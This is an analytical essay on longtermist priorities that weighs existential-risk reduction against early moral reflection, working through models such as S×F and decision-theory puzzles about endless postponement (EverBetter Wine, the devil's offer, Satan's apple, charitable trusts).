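Soon after *The Precipice* came out, readers raised with Ord the difficult objection that reaching security might itself require irreversible choices, which the long reflection would come too late to inform.

One reader gave two examples. The first was that technology might eventually allow small groups to destroy civilisation. Survival may then depend on much stronger policing and global governance, a possibility Bostrom has discussed. Such a system could become permanently totalitarian, or it could entrench norms of caution so extreme that they stifle free thought. The second example was advanced AI. To avoid building a disastrously misaligned system, people might have to make choices about its goals that are hard to undo, and they would need at least some idea beforehand of what they ultimately valued.

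Another reader went further, arguing that once humanity has an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that shares its values, humans would have little left to reflect on, and the AGI could speed up whatever reflection remained. Most of the reflection would therefore have to come before AGI.

Ord's definitions partly answer the policing example. *The Precipice* classifies existential catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. A permanent police state that left the future with little or no value would belong in the last group, so humanity would not have reached security by creating it. If a surveillance system removed 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk but carried a 0.5-point risk of permanent tyranny, it would raise total existential risk by 0.3 points, and anyone trying to minimise the total should reject it.

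This also explains how aiming for zero risk could be counter-productive. Removing the last few dangers may require measures that are more dangerous than the dangers themselves. Even a civilisation that cared only about existential risk would then have a reason to stop adding security measures while some risk remained.

The definitions solve only part of the problem, because somebody still has to judge which permanent arrangements would be dystopian. Most people can recognise totalitarianism without centuries of moral philosophy, but it is much harder to say whether a permanent ban on creating digital minds would be a wise precaution or the loss of most of the future's value. The answer depends on questions about consciousness and population ethics that the strategy leaves for later. If security requires such a decision, people have to reflect on it before security is complete, however low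 a priority they give the remaining questions.

In his 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill anticipated something like the AGI objection. He said that fast or even medium-speed progress in AI might suddenly force society to think harder about where it ought to go. But he thought it would be reckless to tell a very intelligent system to work out what was right and then do it. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, or perhaps new kinds of moral experience. People would still make the decisions, though they might hand over some of them over a very long period. An AGI would then make reflection faster and better without making it unnecessary, provided that its builders had not already given it a fixed moral goal, which is a choice for the security phase.

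The long reflection may need dangerous enforcement too. If a few people can launch self-replicating probes towards other stars, the rest of humanity may be unable to catch the probes and would then lose the choice about settlement. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that preventing this could require an intrusive world government. A society that lived under such restraint for thousands of years might also come to regard it as ideal and never vote to leave, so humanity could start reflecting on time and never finish.

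### Preparing the conditions for reflection

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk, argues that avoiding catastrophe is necessary for a great future but not sufficient. He thinks that if humanity does achieve a great future, it will almost certainly be because a good process of reflection led it there. He therefore wants people to work now both on reducing existential risk and on making such a process more likely, which they can do without settling moral questions early.

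He argues that people can usually make detailed plans for less than twenty years ahead, and can rarely foresee the effects of their actions beyond about a thousand years. Extinction is an exception, because a world without humans stays that way. It is what dynamical systems theory calls a basin of attraction, a set of states that a system does not leave once it has entered. Preventing extinction can therefore have predictable effects over millions of years.

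Cotton-Barratt suggests that good reflective governance may be another such basin. A civilisation that made wise decisions would see the importance of passing on power to institutions at least as wise, so good decision-making could sustain itself. People who care about the distant future could then hope, within the next thousand years, to make humanity less likely to fall into catastrophe and more likely to come under good reflective governance.

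He doesn't think anyone should try to reach that state soon. Nobody knows exactly which values and habits of thought it requires, and he worries more about leaving out something essential than about including something unnecessary. Worse, other forms of reflective government could also sustain themselves. A thoughtful dictatorship might preserve itself just as carefully while missing most of what matters. For the next couple of decades, he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, build tools that support them, and study what good reflective governance might look like.

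This is a modest programme, and much of it would probably also reduce existential risk. It depends on two claims that Cotton-Barratt offers tentatively. One is that great futures rarely come about without good reflection. The other is that the set of starting points that lead to good reflection is neither so large that humanity will end up in it anyway nor so small that nobody could aim for it. His intuition is that the set is not vanishingly small, but he says he has no careful argument for this. If nearly every surviving civilisation would come to reflect well, his proposal would mostly hasten that outcome, and Bostrom's preference for safety over speed would apply.

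He also thinks reflection need not be a separate phase. A civilisation might keep reflecting for as long as it exists, taking up new questions as they arise. Reflection would then have no single starting date to postpone, although people could still neglect it for a very long time.

### What changes as humanity becomes safer

Arel argues more directly for reflection in the forum essay, defining "optimal reflection" as whatever feasible process of working out humanity's strategy has the highest expected value. That process could be the long reflection, good reflective governance, or coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

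Arel's comparison with AI safety work depends on several conditions, including that reflection does not significantly increase the risk of extinction and that some lasting lock-in eventually happens. Without lock-in, later events would probably undo the successes of both reflection and safety work. Arel thinks it plausible that a powerful group of people could use moderately advanced AI to lock in its own values before any AI system could seize control. If so, people cannot safely postpone the question of values until they have solved the problem of controlling AI.

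The break-even numbers also bear on the claim that the case for delay repeats at every later date. With a 44% chance of survival, an extra percentage point of survival or of good reflection was worth about 0.04. If safety work raises that chance to 90% and nothing else changes, a further point of survival is still worth about 0.04, but a further point of good reflection is worth about 0.08, because humanity would survive to benefit from it in 90% of cases. Reflection therefore becomes more valuable relative to safety work as humanity becomes safer. This shift would be faster if the last few points of safety were harder to gain.

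How far it moves depends on how much good reflection improves the future. If reflection only doubled the value, then at a 90% chance of survival a point of safety would be worth about 0.013 and a point of reflection 0.009. Safety would stay ahead unless a unit of effort raised the chance of good reflection about one and a half times as much as it raised the chance of survival. Arel's rough estimate of a fivefold advantage would be more than enough, but the advantage would shrink as more people took up the work. (The S and F model, which multiplies the probability of avoiding catastrophe by the value of the future that follows, has the same structure.)

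Work on reflection may be neglected without being tractable, and Arel concedes that persuading decision-makers may be the biggest challenge. AI safety researchers can already offer governments concrete proposals, while advocates of reflection would first have to design some. Arel suggests starting with a small "seed" process that people can improve before using it on the deepest questions. Another suggestion is a political compromise in which everyone on Earth gets almost any utopia they like, but nobody may leave the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until the reflection is complete. Arel expects advanced AI to make this economically feasible. Hanson's objection would still apply, because somebody would have to enforce the ban on leaving.

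### Better tools and wasted work

The most natural reply to all these proposals is that later people will do the work better. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favour of the idea, argues that AI-assisted reflection might eventually make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. It also argues that humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers, so it is worth waiting for better ones before making cosmic-scale decisions. The essay adds that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and that nobody could realistically freeze progress for a thousand years while people reflected.

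If this is right, much early work on the answers themselves may be wasted. If five years of AI-assisted reflection could match a thousand years of human thought, ten years of human effort today would save our successors about eighteen days. People who could find or prevent a serious danger in those ten years should probably do that instead.

But the reply doesn't apply equally to every kind of early work. Better tools can't reopen a choice that somebody has already closed, and they are of little use to people who have no interest in the question. A researcher who helps to prevent the first powerful AI systems from locking in one group's values is doing something that a later philosopher couldn't, and so is MacAskill when he tries to get moral questions taken seriously. Such work has a deadline, which was Bostrom's own reason for favouring research on AI safety.

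Better tools also give people a reason to keep waiting, because next year's tools will be better again, but people can change tools while they reflect. If reflection would take a thousand years with today's tools, and tools became 10% faster every year, people who had to choose one set of tools and keep it would finish soonest by waiting about 48 years and then reflecting for about ten. People who started now and adopted each improvement as it arrived would finish in about 48 years, ten years earlier. They would do only about 6% of the work in the first twenty years, so starting at once is a small advantage, and it could easily be outweighed if the same people were badly needed for safety work.

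## Puzzles in which one more delay always looks better

If next year's tools will always be better than this year's, there is always a reason to wait another year. Decision theorists have studied such choices since at least the 1980s, mostly through hypothetical cases about wine, charity and the afterlife. In several of these cases, sensible reasoning seems to lead to waiting forever.

### Wine, Hell and a charitable trust

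In a 1983 article quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), John Pollock imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. If the owner of EverBetter Wine is immortal, it is always better to wait until tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never tastes the wine.

In Edward Gracely's 1988 puzzle, retold in Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012), Ms C dies and goes to Hell, where the devil offers her one game of chance. If she wins she can go to Heaven, and if she loses she stays in Hell forever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 if she plays tomorrow, and so on. After a year it is about 0.997268, and one more day adds only about 0.000007. But 0.000007 of an infinite reward is still infinite, while another day in Hell brings only a finite amount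 of torment. So it seems she should always wait another day, but if she does, she never plays and stays in Hell forever.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a bargain called "Trumped" in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Donald Trump has just arrived in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Afterwards he will return to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. Each time he is about to leave Hell, God offers to add two more days in Heaven in exchange for one more day in Hell. If he stopped after ten deals, he would get twenty days in Heaven for ten in Hell, which is a good bargain. But he accepts every deal, so he spends eternity in Hell and would have done better to refuse the first one.

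The most realistic of these puzzles comes from Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995). A donor puts money into a trust that will eventually pay for work against famine and poverty. In *Paradoxes from A to Z* (2012), Clark assumes that the world will last forever and that the money grows somewhat faster than the need for it. Whatever payout date the donor chooses, a later one would help more people, but a trust that never pays out helps nobody. Landesman also had a practical interest in the problem, because he had set up a century-spanning trust with his peers.

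Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, shows that a case for delay needs few assumptions. The argument assumes that future lives matter as much as present ones, that people will go on dying of cheaply preventable causes for the foreseeable future, and that either savings earn interest or saving a life gets cheaper. On these assumptions, $100 will save more people later than it would today, so donors should let people starve now. Moller wants to explain this argument, not to vindicate it, and he gives several reasons why the delay need not be indefinite. Easily preventable deaths may largely end in the next few centuries, and the money in a trust meant to pay out in a thousand years may well never reach the needy. The benefits of early aid can also compound, because healthier people build a more productive economy for their descendants.

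Some effective altruists call the problem the philanthropist's paradox. It takes a different form for a donor who cares only about people alive when the decision is made. Suppose that the donor's money doubles every fifty years. In two hundred years it could do sixteen times as much good, but everyone now alive would be dead, so the donor decides to spend it in fifty years instead. But by then a new set of people is alive, and the donor decides for the same reason to wait another fifty years, so there is always a definite date for spending the money, but the donor keeps postponing it.

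In the puzzles of the wine, the devil's offer, "Trumped" and the trust, no date for stopping is best, even at the outset. Each postponement improves the outcome as long as the waiting eventually ends, but never stopping is worse than stopping at almost any point. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) call this "discontinuity at infinity" in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. The longer Ms C plans to wait, the closer her chance of winning comes to certainty, but she has no chance if she plans to wait forever. Rubio applies the same structure in *God Meets Satan's Apple* to a God who could always have created a better world. Creating nothing wouldn't solve God's problem, because some other option is better than that too.

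### When growth and risk produce a best date

The basic versions of these puzzles leave out the risk that something goes wrong during the wait. Adding that risk produces a best time to stop waiting in some cases but not others.

Suppose a trust of $1,000 grows by 5% a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of losing all of it to war, fraud or a change in the law. Waiting another year multiplies the expected payout by 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395, a gain of almost 4%.

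| Planned payout | Chance that the trust survives | Size if it survives | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | 37% | $132,000 | $48,000 |
| After 200 years | 13% | $17 million | $2.3 million |
| After 500 years | 0.7% | $39 trillion | $260 billion |

The expected payout rises every year without limit, so trustees who try to maximise it never spend the money and eventually lose it. About half of such trusts would be gone within 69 years. A higher risk of loss wouldn't give the trustees a sensible date to pay out either, because they should pay out at once if the risk is above about 4.8% a year and always wait if it is below that.

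The trustees might escape the puzzle by caring about more than the expected payout. Moller points out that someone might reasonably prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 201. A donor with that attitude would reject the 500-year plan, which has a more than 99% chance of helping nobody.

Now suppose instead that the trust starts with nothing and grows by a fixed amount, b dollars a year, and that the yearly risk of losing it is a. After t years it is worth bt if it still exists, and the chance that it still exists is e^(−at). The expected payout is therefore

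b × t × e^(−at).

This rises until t = 1/a and falls afterwards. With a risk of 1% a year, the best date is t = 100 years, whatever the value of b.

Trustees who look only one year ahead would choose the same date. If the trust gains $10,000 a year, it holds $500,000 after 50 years. Waiting another year would then add $10,000 but carry a 1% risk of losing the $500,000, an expected loss of $5,000, so they wait. After 100 years the expected loss equals the $10,000 gain, and after 150 years it would be $15,000.

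*An optimal stopping paradox*, an online forum post, describes this case using a company that gains value steadily but may shut down at any time. The post concludes that the owner would never sell. It argues that because neither the growth nor the risk changes, the owner faces "the exact same problem" at every moment, so anyone who decides to wait at the start will always wait.

However, the problem changes as the company ages, because the owner has more to lose. The post considers choosing the best date in advance and sticking to it, but treats the sale as irrational once that date arrives. An owner whose company has survived to the best date, 1/a, would want to sell even without having planned to. The post also mentions a company whose value grows faster, as the cube of time. The paradox doesn't return in that case, because there is still a best date, 3/a, which is 300 years at a 1% risk.

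The post's reasoning does fit the trust that grows by 5% a year, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow in proportion. Each year's decision is the same as the last, but with larger stakes.

Small changes to the devil's offer also give Ms C a best day to play. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each day that the devil will withdraw the offer. Her overall chance of reaching Heaven peaks at about 99.8% if she plays after about 1,000 days. Waiting longer lowers that chance, however good Heaven is. Or suppose the devil never withdraws the offer, but Heaven and Hell both end in a billion years. She can then expect the most time in Heaven if she plays after about 1,650 years. Making the afterlife a hundred times longer would make her best wait only about ten times longer.

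### Binding and its critics

Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald's mistake in "Trumped" is easy to find. He judges each deal on its own, without considering which later deals he will accept, and two days in Heaven are worth nothing to him if he never gets there. What he should do instead depends on details the story omits, such as whether God would repeat the offer after a refusal.

In a harder case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She wants as much apple as possible, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and she must leave if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, since one extra piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

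Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve should reject this reasoning if she makes all her choices at once. When there are infinitely many choices, taking the better option in each can result in a terrible plan. She should take some very large finite number of pieces, although no such number is best.

If she chooses one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to a plan such as stopping after a million pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't, and is sure her present choice won't influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. Merely intending to stop after a million wouldn't help, because the next piece would still be worth taking. In their view she suffers because she can't bind herself, and that inability is not a failure of rationality.

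To make this easier to accept, they hand Eve's decisions to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser cares only about Eve and decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the others should do the same for their pieces. This version is the closest to the deferral argument, with generations in place of advisers. *Deciding and time* (2014) extends the analysis to the devil's offer, including a variant in which Ms C doesn't know that she faces infinitely many choices. A generation that thinks of its own postponement as the last could easily be in her position.

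The comparison with the advisers is imperfect. No single adviser can save Eve, because infinitely many others remain if one refuses a piece, but a single trustee can end the waiting by paying out. A trustee who knows that no successor will ever pay should pay now, since a small sum is better than nothing. Waiting makes sense only for a trustee who expects a later one to pay, and if every trustee waits, that expectation is always false.

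Perfect foresight wouldn't help the trustees settle on a date either. Suppose that trustee 100 pays because every later trustee would wait forever. Trustee 101 would have the same reason to pay, so trustee 100 should have waited. No fixed pattern of choices is stable if every trustee can foresee all the others' choices.

Similarly, a generation that knows its last twenty predecessors all postponed reflection has good evidence that its successors will too, so it shouldn't assume that postponing only causes a delay. Suppose the future would be nearly worthless without reflection, and postponing for another century raised the chance of never reflecting by one in a million. By Bostrom's exchange rate, the expected loss from that added risk would be about ten times the loss from the delay.

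Binding would have to be extremely reliable to help Eve. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, makes it certain that she will take infinitely many. The same arithmetic counts against reflection being postponed forever. If each century had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a generation that ignored the deferral argument and began to reflect, the average wait would be 100,000 years, but a catastrophe or lock-in could easily come first.

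Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks that Arntzenius and colleagues excuse standard decision theory too easily. In his version of the apple case, the whole apple is worth one unit to Eve and expulsion costs her ten. She knows in advance that following the standard theory will leave her nine units worse off than taking nothing, yet under that theory she should still keep taking pieces. Meacham replies that saying she would be fine if she could bind herself only means that she would be fine in a different situation.

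The excuse is weaker because at least one decision rule avoids the disaster. Under Meacham's rule, Eve should do whatever belongs to a plan she would have wanted to bind herself to at the start. She may then stop after 100 pieces, with almost the whole apple, even though she never made a commitment. Meacham also sketches a version for many agents, in which each plays a part in the best overall plan. He concedes that his rule gives odd advice in other cases, such as that an alcoholic should go to a bar and not drink, even if she expects that she would drink once there.

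Meacham's objection seems right, and his rule for many agents is a natural one for generations to follow. But the rule assumes they have a common plan. When no date is best, many dates are acceptable, so two generations could both follow the rule while aiming at different dates.

Bartha and colleagues consider whether Eve could reason her way to a stopping point. In their model, she estimates how likely she is to take each piece, then keeps revising each estimate according to what looks best given the others, until none of them changes. She might settle on stopping after a hundred pieces because she is certain that, if she took one more, she would take all the rest. But she could also settle on stopping after a thousand, or on taking every piece, so the model doesn't determine when she should stop.

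Philosophers often argue that preferences are irrational if they expose someone to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the person worse off. Eve is vulnerable to a money pump although her preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha and colleagues also conclude that such arguments are invalid if neither binding nor deliberation solves her problem.

### Choosing a date that is good enough

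Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. Clark thinks it is the natural response to the charitable trust, where no date is best. Meacham adopts a similar rule for cases without a best act. Under this rule, an act is permissible if it comes extremely close to the upper limit on how well someone can do or, if there is no limit, exceeds some very high level.

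Ms C loses very little by satisficing. Her chance of winning can never exceed 1, so if she plays after a thousand days, when her chance is about 99.9%, she gives up at most a tenth of a percentage point. The trust that grows by 5% a year has no such ceiling, so it is hard to call any payout date good enough merely because it comes close to the best. Trustees who plan to pay out after 500 years can expect less than one two-hundred-millionth of what they would expect from a thousand-year plan.

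Clark looks instead to the trust's purpose. Since the money grows faster than famine and poverty, it will eventually be enough to end them. If the fund starts at a thousandth of the amount needed and grows by 5% a year while the amount needed grows by 3%, this takes about 360 years. The trust could do more good if it continued, but Clark considers it "surely defensible" to stop once it can achieve its aim. He admits that a much earlier date would probably also be good enough.

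Reflection resembles the devil's offer more than the trust, because humanity's chance of survival can't exceed 1 either. Once the total remaining risk is one in a thousand, further waiting can add at most a tenth of a percentage point to that chance. So it is reasonable to fix a threshold in advance, as Ord's risk budget would, without worrying too much about its exact level. But by Bostrom's exchange rate, that gain is worth a million years of delay. Someone who accepts the rate may not consider the threshold good enough, but they don't need to settle for a good-enough date to stop waiting, because the rate already gives them the best one.

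### How far reflection resembles the puzzles

Each generation inherits the choice between reflecting and waiting, and can't bind the next to its decision. The advisers and trustees are in a similar position, but that position leads to endless waiting only under further conditions, which reflection may not meet.

The basic form of the puzzle disappears if humanity's usable future is finite. The value of starting to reflect then declines gradually towards zero as the starting date approaches the end of that future, without the sudden drop at never starting that Bartha and colleagues identify. Some earlier date must therefore be best, although it could still be very late.

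Losses from delay can also remove the puzzle, even if the future is infinite, but they don't always. A yearly risk gave the steadily growing company a best date, whereas the trustees whose money grew by 5% a year could always expect to gain more than they lost by waiting. Humanity can't stay in the trustees' position for long. A 90% chance of survival can grow by 5% only twice before a third increase would take it above 100%. Even so, a loss counts against delay only if starting to reflect would avoid it.

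Shrinking gains from safety work make the puzzle less severe but don't solve it. Ms C gains less from each successive day and still has no best date, because a day in Hell is negligible next to an infinite reward. The shrinking gains only limit how much she can lose by stopping early. When each year of delay also brings a fixed loss, shrinking gains do produce a best date, as they did under Bostrom's exchange rate.

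Once there is a best date that every generation recognises, no generation needs to bind another. People who reach that date will want to start, just as the owner of the company wants to sell. But being unable to bind later generations still matters if generations use different standards, as with the donor who only cares about living people. A finite universe wouldn't solve the donor's problem, since the money would be given away at the end, long after everyone the donor originally wanted to help had died.

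Generations could fall into the same pattern without caring any less about the distant future. Suppose each one resolves to reflect once it has halved the risk it inherited, and that halving the risk takes a lifetime. Each generation reaches its goal just as it hands over to the next, which resolves to halve the risk again before reflecting. Reflection never begins, although no generation decides to postpone it forever. If the risk had started at 10% and every generation had kept to a fixed target of one in a thousand, they would have reached it after seven generations.

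## The world government example: safety weighed against the quality of the future

In the puzzles about waiting, the prize is fixed, so each extra day improves Ms C's chance of reaching Heaven without changing Heaven itself. Real safety measures, however, can change the future they protect. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi build their case against maxipok around a measure that makes humanity safer but its future worse.

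### A safer future that is worth less

In the example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments could form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian rule, making civilisation worth 5% less at every later time.

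If a surviving future without the world government has a value of 1, the expected values are:

- without the world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- with the world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

So forming the world government is a mistake. Under maxipok, people should form it anyway, because doing so raises the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and a permanent loss of 5% is far too small to count as one. Ord's definitions would have given people a reason to avoid a surveillance state that risked permanent tyranny, but they provide no reason to avoid this government.

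MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. P₀ and K₀ are their values in a baseline where people waste the time or money in question, and P₁ and K₁ are their values if people take the action. Then

overall impact = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The action's existential impact is (P₁ − P₀) × K₀, and its trajectory impact is P₁ × (K₁ − K₀). For the world government, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Someone who follows maxipok counts only the existential impact.

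The verdict would change if the danger were larger or more persistent. If the government would reduce the future's value by 5%, it is worth forming only if it removes more than five percentage points of risk. A threat that came back at 1% every century would exceed that threshold within six centuries, because the chance of surviving all six is about 94%. People could still accept the risk for a century or two while they looked for a defence that sacrificed less of the future's value, but they would lose that option if they had already locked the government in.

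Nearly all the damage comes from the government being permanent. If the same government lasted only a century, the 5% loss would amount to five years out of a future of perhaps a billion years. MacAskill and Assadi suggest writing reauthorisation clauses into major treaties, so that the treaties lapse unless governments renew them. A world government with such a clause would be well worth having, provided that it did give up power. If there were a one-in-five chance that it would keep power forever, the expected loss would be 1%, which would cancel the advantage.

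### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill and Philip Trammell developed the same idea into a simple model in *Supplement* (2025), part of a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. They give a value of 1 to the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. A future is near-worthless if its value is within 0.001 of zero.

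S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 that practically guarantees a near-worthless future. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives both this century and the centuries after it. Let Q be the probability of surviving those later centuries, given that humanity survives this one. A catastrophe this century leaves almost no value, and so does one soon afterwards, because nearly all the value lies in the distant future. That leaves S × Q × F. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing people do now changes Q, so it multiplies every option equally and drops out:

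EV ≈ S × F.

Their assumption about Q fits badly with Ord's idea of existential security, since the point of lasting safeguards is to raise Q. But the reasoning below still works if S instead stands for the chance of surviving over all time.

Suppose that a unit of effort could either raise S by d or raise F by f. Raising S adds d × F to the expected value, and raising F adds S × f. Safety is the better use of the effort only if d × F is greater than S × f, or equivalently

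d/S > f/F.

The test is whether the effort would increase the chance of survival (S) by a larger fraction than it would increase the value of survival (F). The world government fails because it raises S by about 1% and lowers F by 5%, relative to their previous levels.

As in Arel's break-even case, the size of the future cancels out, whether it holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². Size alone therefore never favours safety over a lasting improvement, because having 10⁵² lives at stake is as good a reason to improve those lives as to put safety first.

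Bostrom's exchange rate depends on how long the future lasts only because a delay of fixed length uses up a smaller share of a longer future. When the only loss is time, a long future therefore strengthens the case for safety by making f/F tiny. But if late reflection would make the whole future 1% worse, f/F is 1% however long the future lasts.

### How much room is left to improve each factor

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point brings this to 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point brings it to 0.088, a gain of 0.008, eight times as much.

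They prefer to compare equal proportional progress on each problem. Removing 1% of the risk of catastrophe raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.0002. Removing 1% of the shortfall in F raises it by 0.9 points and adds 0.0072, or 36 times as much. The ratio is so large partly because F has much further to rise. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that, on the same numbers, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

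| S | F | One point of F compared with one point of S | Closing the same fraction of each shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

MacAskill and Trammell consider the other three rows a reasonable range, and put the comparison in the last column at roughly 100 times. That figure depends heavily on F, which nobody knows how to measure. MacAskill thinks F is low because very good futures are a narrow target, which people who merely survive would probably miss. The top row, where the two problems are nearly the same size, is a better starting point for a reader who thinks most surviving civilisations would do rather well.

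They also argue that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than S × F suggests, because the worlds that need saving are probably in poor shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10% and the average risk is 20%. If somebody then prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so its expected F is only 1.9%. (Survival is itself evidence of a well-run world, so the figure to compare this with is strictly about 12%.)

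If that correlation is real, then safety work mostly saves civilisations that are unlikely to use their survival well, and it is hard to assume that such a civilisation will eventually reflect on its own. MacAskill and Trammell mention an opposing consideration, which is that if very capable AI needs little computing power, takeover would be more likely, but the future could also contain more value. They find this less convincing, though they call the matter debatable.

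The ratios in the table compare the sizes of the two problems, not how much effort can achieve on each. MacAskill and Trammell concede that if the case for working on F fails, "it probably fails here". A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research. But improving the rules for space settlement or the rights of digital minds usually requires regulation, often international, which some people may oppose out of self-interest. The work may also take too long to produce results, or concern problems that far more capable AI systems will later handle better.

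The neglect of work on the future's quality partly makes up for this. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, from which MacAskill and Trammell infer that Americans would collectively pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Nobody has a comparable wish to see distant galaxies put to their best use. But MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that this could also make safety the easier cause, because its advocates only need to inform people of a danger, not change what people want.

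They guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times as neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Combined with a hundredfold difference in scale, this would make the next unit of effort 10 to 1,000 times as valuable when spent on F. They conclude only that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable in value, and MacAskill cites tractability as the reason he isn't more confident. Their caution seems right, since none of the three factors was measured.

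In the model, tractability is the size of f compared with d. When S is 80% and F is 10%, work that raises S by a full point is still the better choice if the alternative raises F by less than an eighth of a point. The cancellation result therefore leaves open whether reflection should come first. Because the enormous numbers cancel, the argument has to be about d and f, which are hard to estimate.

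### Two examples: dividing the effort, and waiting a decade

The two examples here are this report's own. In the first, one agent controls all the effort available and spends a share x on safety and the rest on reflection, with

S = 0.8 + 0.2√x and F = 0.1 + 0.1√(1 − x).

Putting all the effort into safety would remove all the risk, and putting it all into reflection would double F. The square roots give both kinds of work diminishing returns, so a quarter of the effort achieves half as much as all of it would.

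Putting all the effort into safety gives an expected value of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and putting it all into reflection gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The best division gives safety about 16% of the effort. S is then 0.88, F is about 0.19, and their product is about 0.169. At that point, shifting a little more effort to safety would raise S and lower F by the same proportion.

The 16% depends on how much reflection can achieve, but how the share changes as humanity becomes safer matters more for the deferral argument. The table gives the best share of effort for safety under four sets of assumptions. In each, devoting all effort to safety would remove the remaining risk.

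| Remaining risk | If full effort on reflection raises F from 10% to 20% | If it raises F only from 10% to 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% for safety | 82% for safety |
| 2% | 0.2% for safety | 5% for safety |

In the right-hand column, reflection is a weak tool, and safety rightly gets most of the effort at first. Once the risk has fallen to 2%, reflection gets 95% of the effort. This contradicts the fifth premise of the deferral argument, that the same comparison holds at every later date. The comparison changes because less risk is left to remove, while reflection can still achieve as much as before.

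Reflection always gets some effort in this model because the square roots make the first small amount of effort on anything extremely productive. If returns are constant instead, and reflection can still raise F only to 11%, all the effort should go to safety while the remaining risk is above 10%, and all of it to reflection once the risk is below about 8%. This is close to Ord's order of work, with a safety phase that ends.

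In the second example, a civilisation can either start to reflect now or spend another decade on safety first. If it starts now, it has a 99% chance of surviving, and F is 0.5. Waiting would raise its chance of surviving by a tenth of a percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that some group would lock in its own values during that decade, leaving F at 0.1. Starting to reflect now would prevent this.

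- Gain from extra safety: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005
- Loss from possible lock-in: 0.99 × 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.1) ≈ 0.004

Waiting ten years loses about eight times what it gains. Under Bostrom's exchange rate, reducing risk by a tenth of a percentage point would justify a million years of delay, but in this example it doesn't justify even ten years. Lost time hardly matters in either calculation. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of lock-in is below about one in 800 per decade.

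This lock-in is an existential catastrophe if the definition includes any permanent loss of most of the future's value, but not under MacAskill and Trammell's threshold, because a future worth 10% of the best is far from near-worthless. Under the broader definition, maxipok also counts against waiting, because waiting adds one percentage point of existential risk and removes only a tenth of a point. Maxipok therefore leads to the mistake in this example only when the definition of catastrophe is too narrow.

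### Beckstead's adjustment and Bostrom's reply

The argument for deferring reflection still holds despite these examples if people will reflect later anyway, and just as well. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a forum post, gives three conditions for a change of trajectory: it must have extremely long-lasting effects, be morally significant, and not be something that would have happened a little later anyway. Early reflection that fails the last condition only saves time, as Edison's invention of the light bulb did.

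The argument also holds if nobody can change the value of surviving futures, or if every change except a catastrophe eventually fades. In either case f is practically zero, and any reduction in risk outweighs it.

The debate about these possibilities goes back to Beckstead's objection that Bostrom's argument doesn't support ranking safety above other lasting changes to the world's trajectory. In 2013, he proposed replacing the focus on existential risk with a focus on the whole trajectory. Under his principle, the best action depends primarily on how actions change that trajectory, and preventing a catastrophe is an extreme case of changing it. He considered this principle strictly more plausible than the original, but less focused. He thought it gave some support to broad efforts, such as improving education and political systems, whose lasting effects nobody can foresee in detail, but he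 didn't claim that these efforts were better than work on particular risks.

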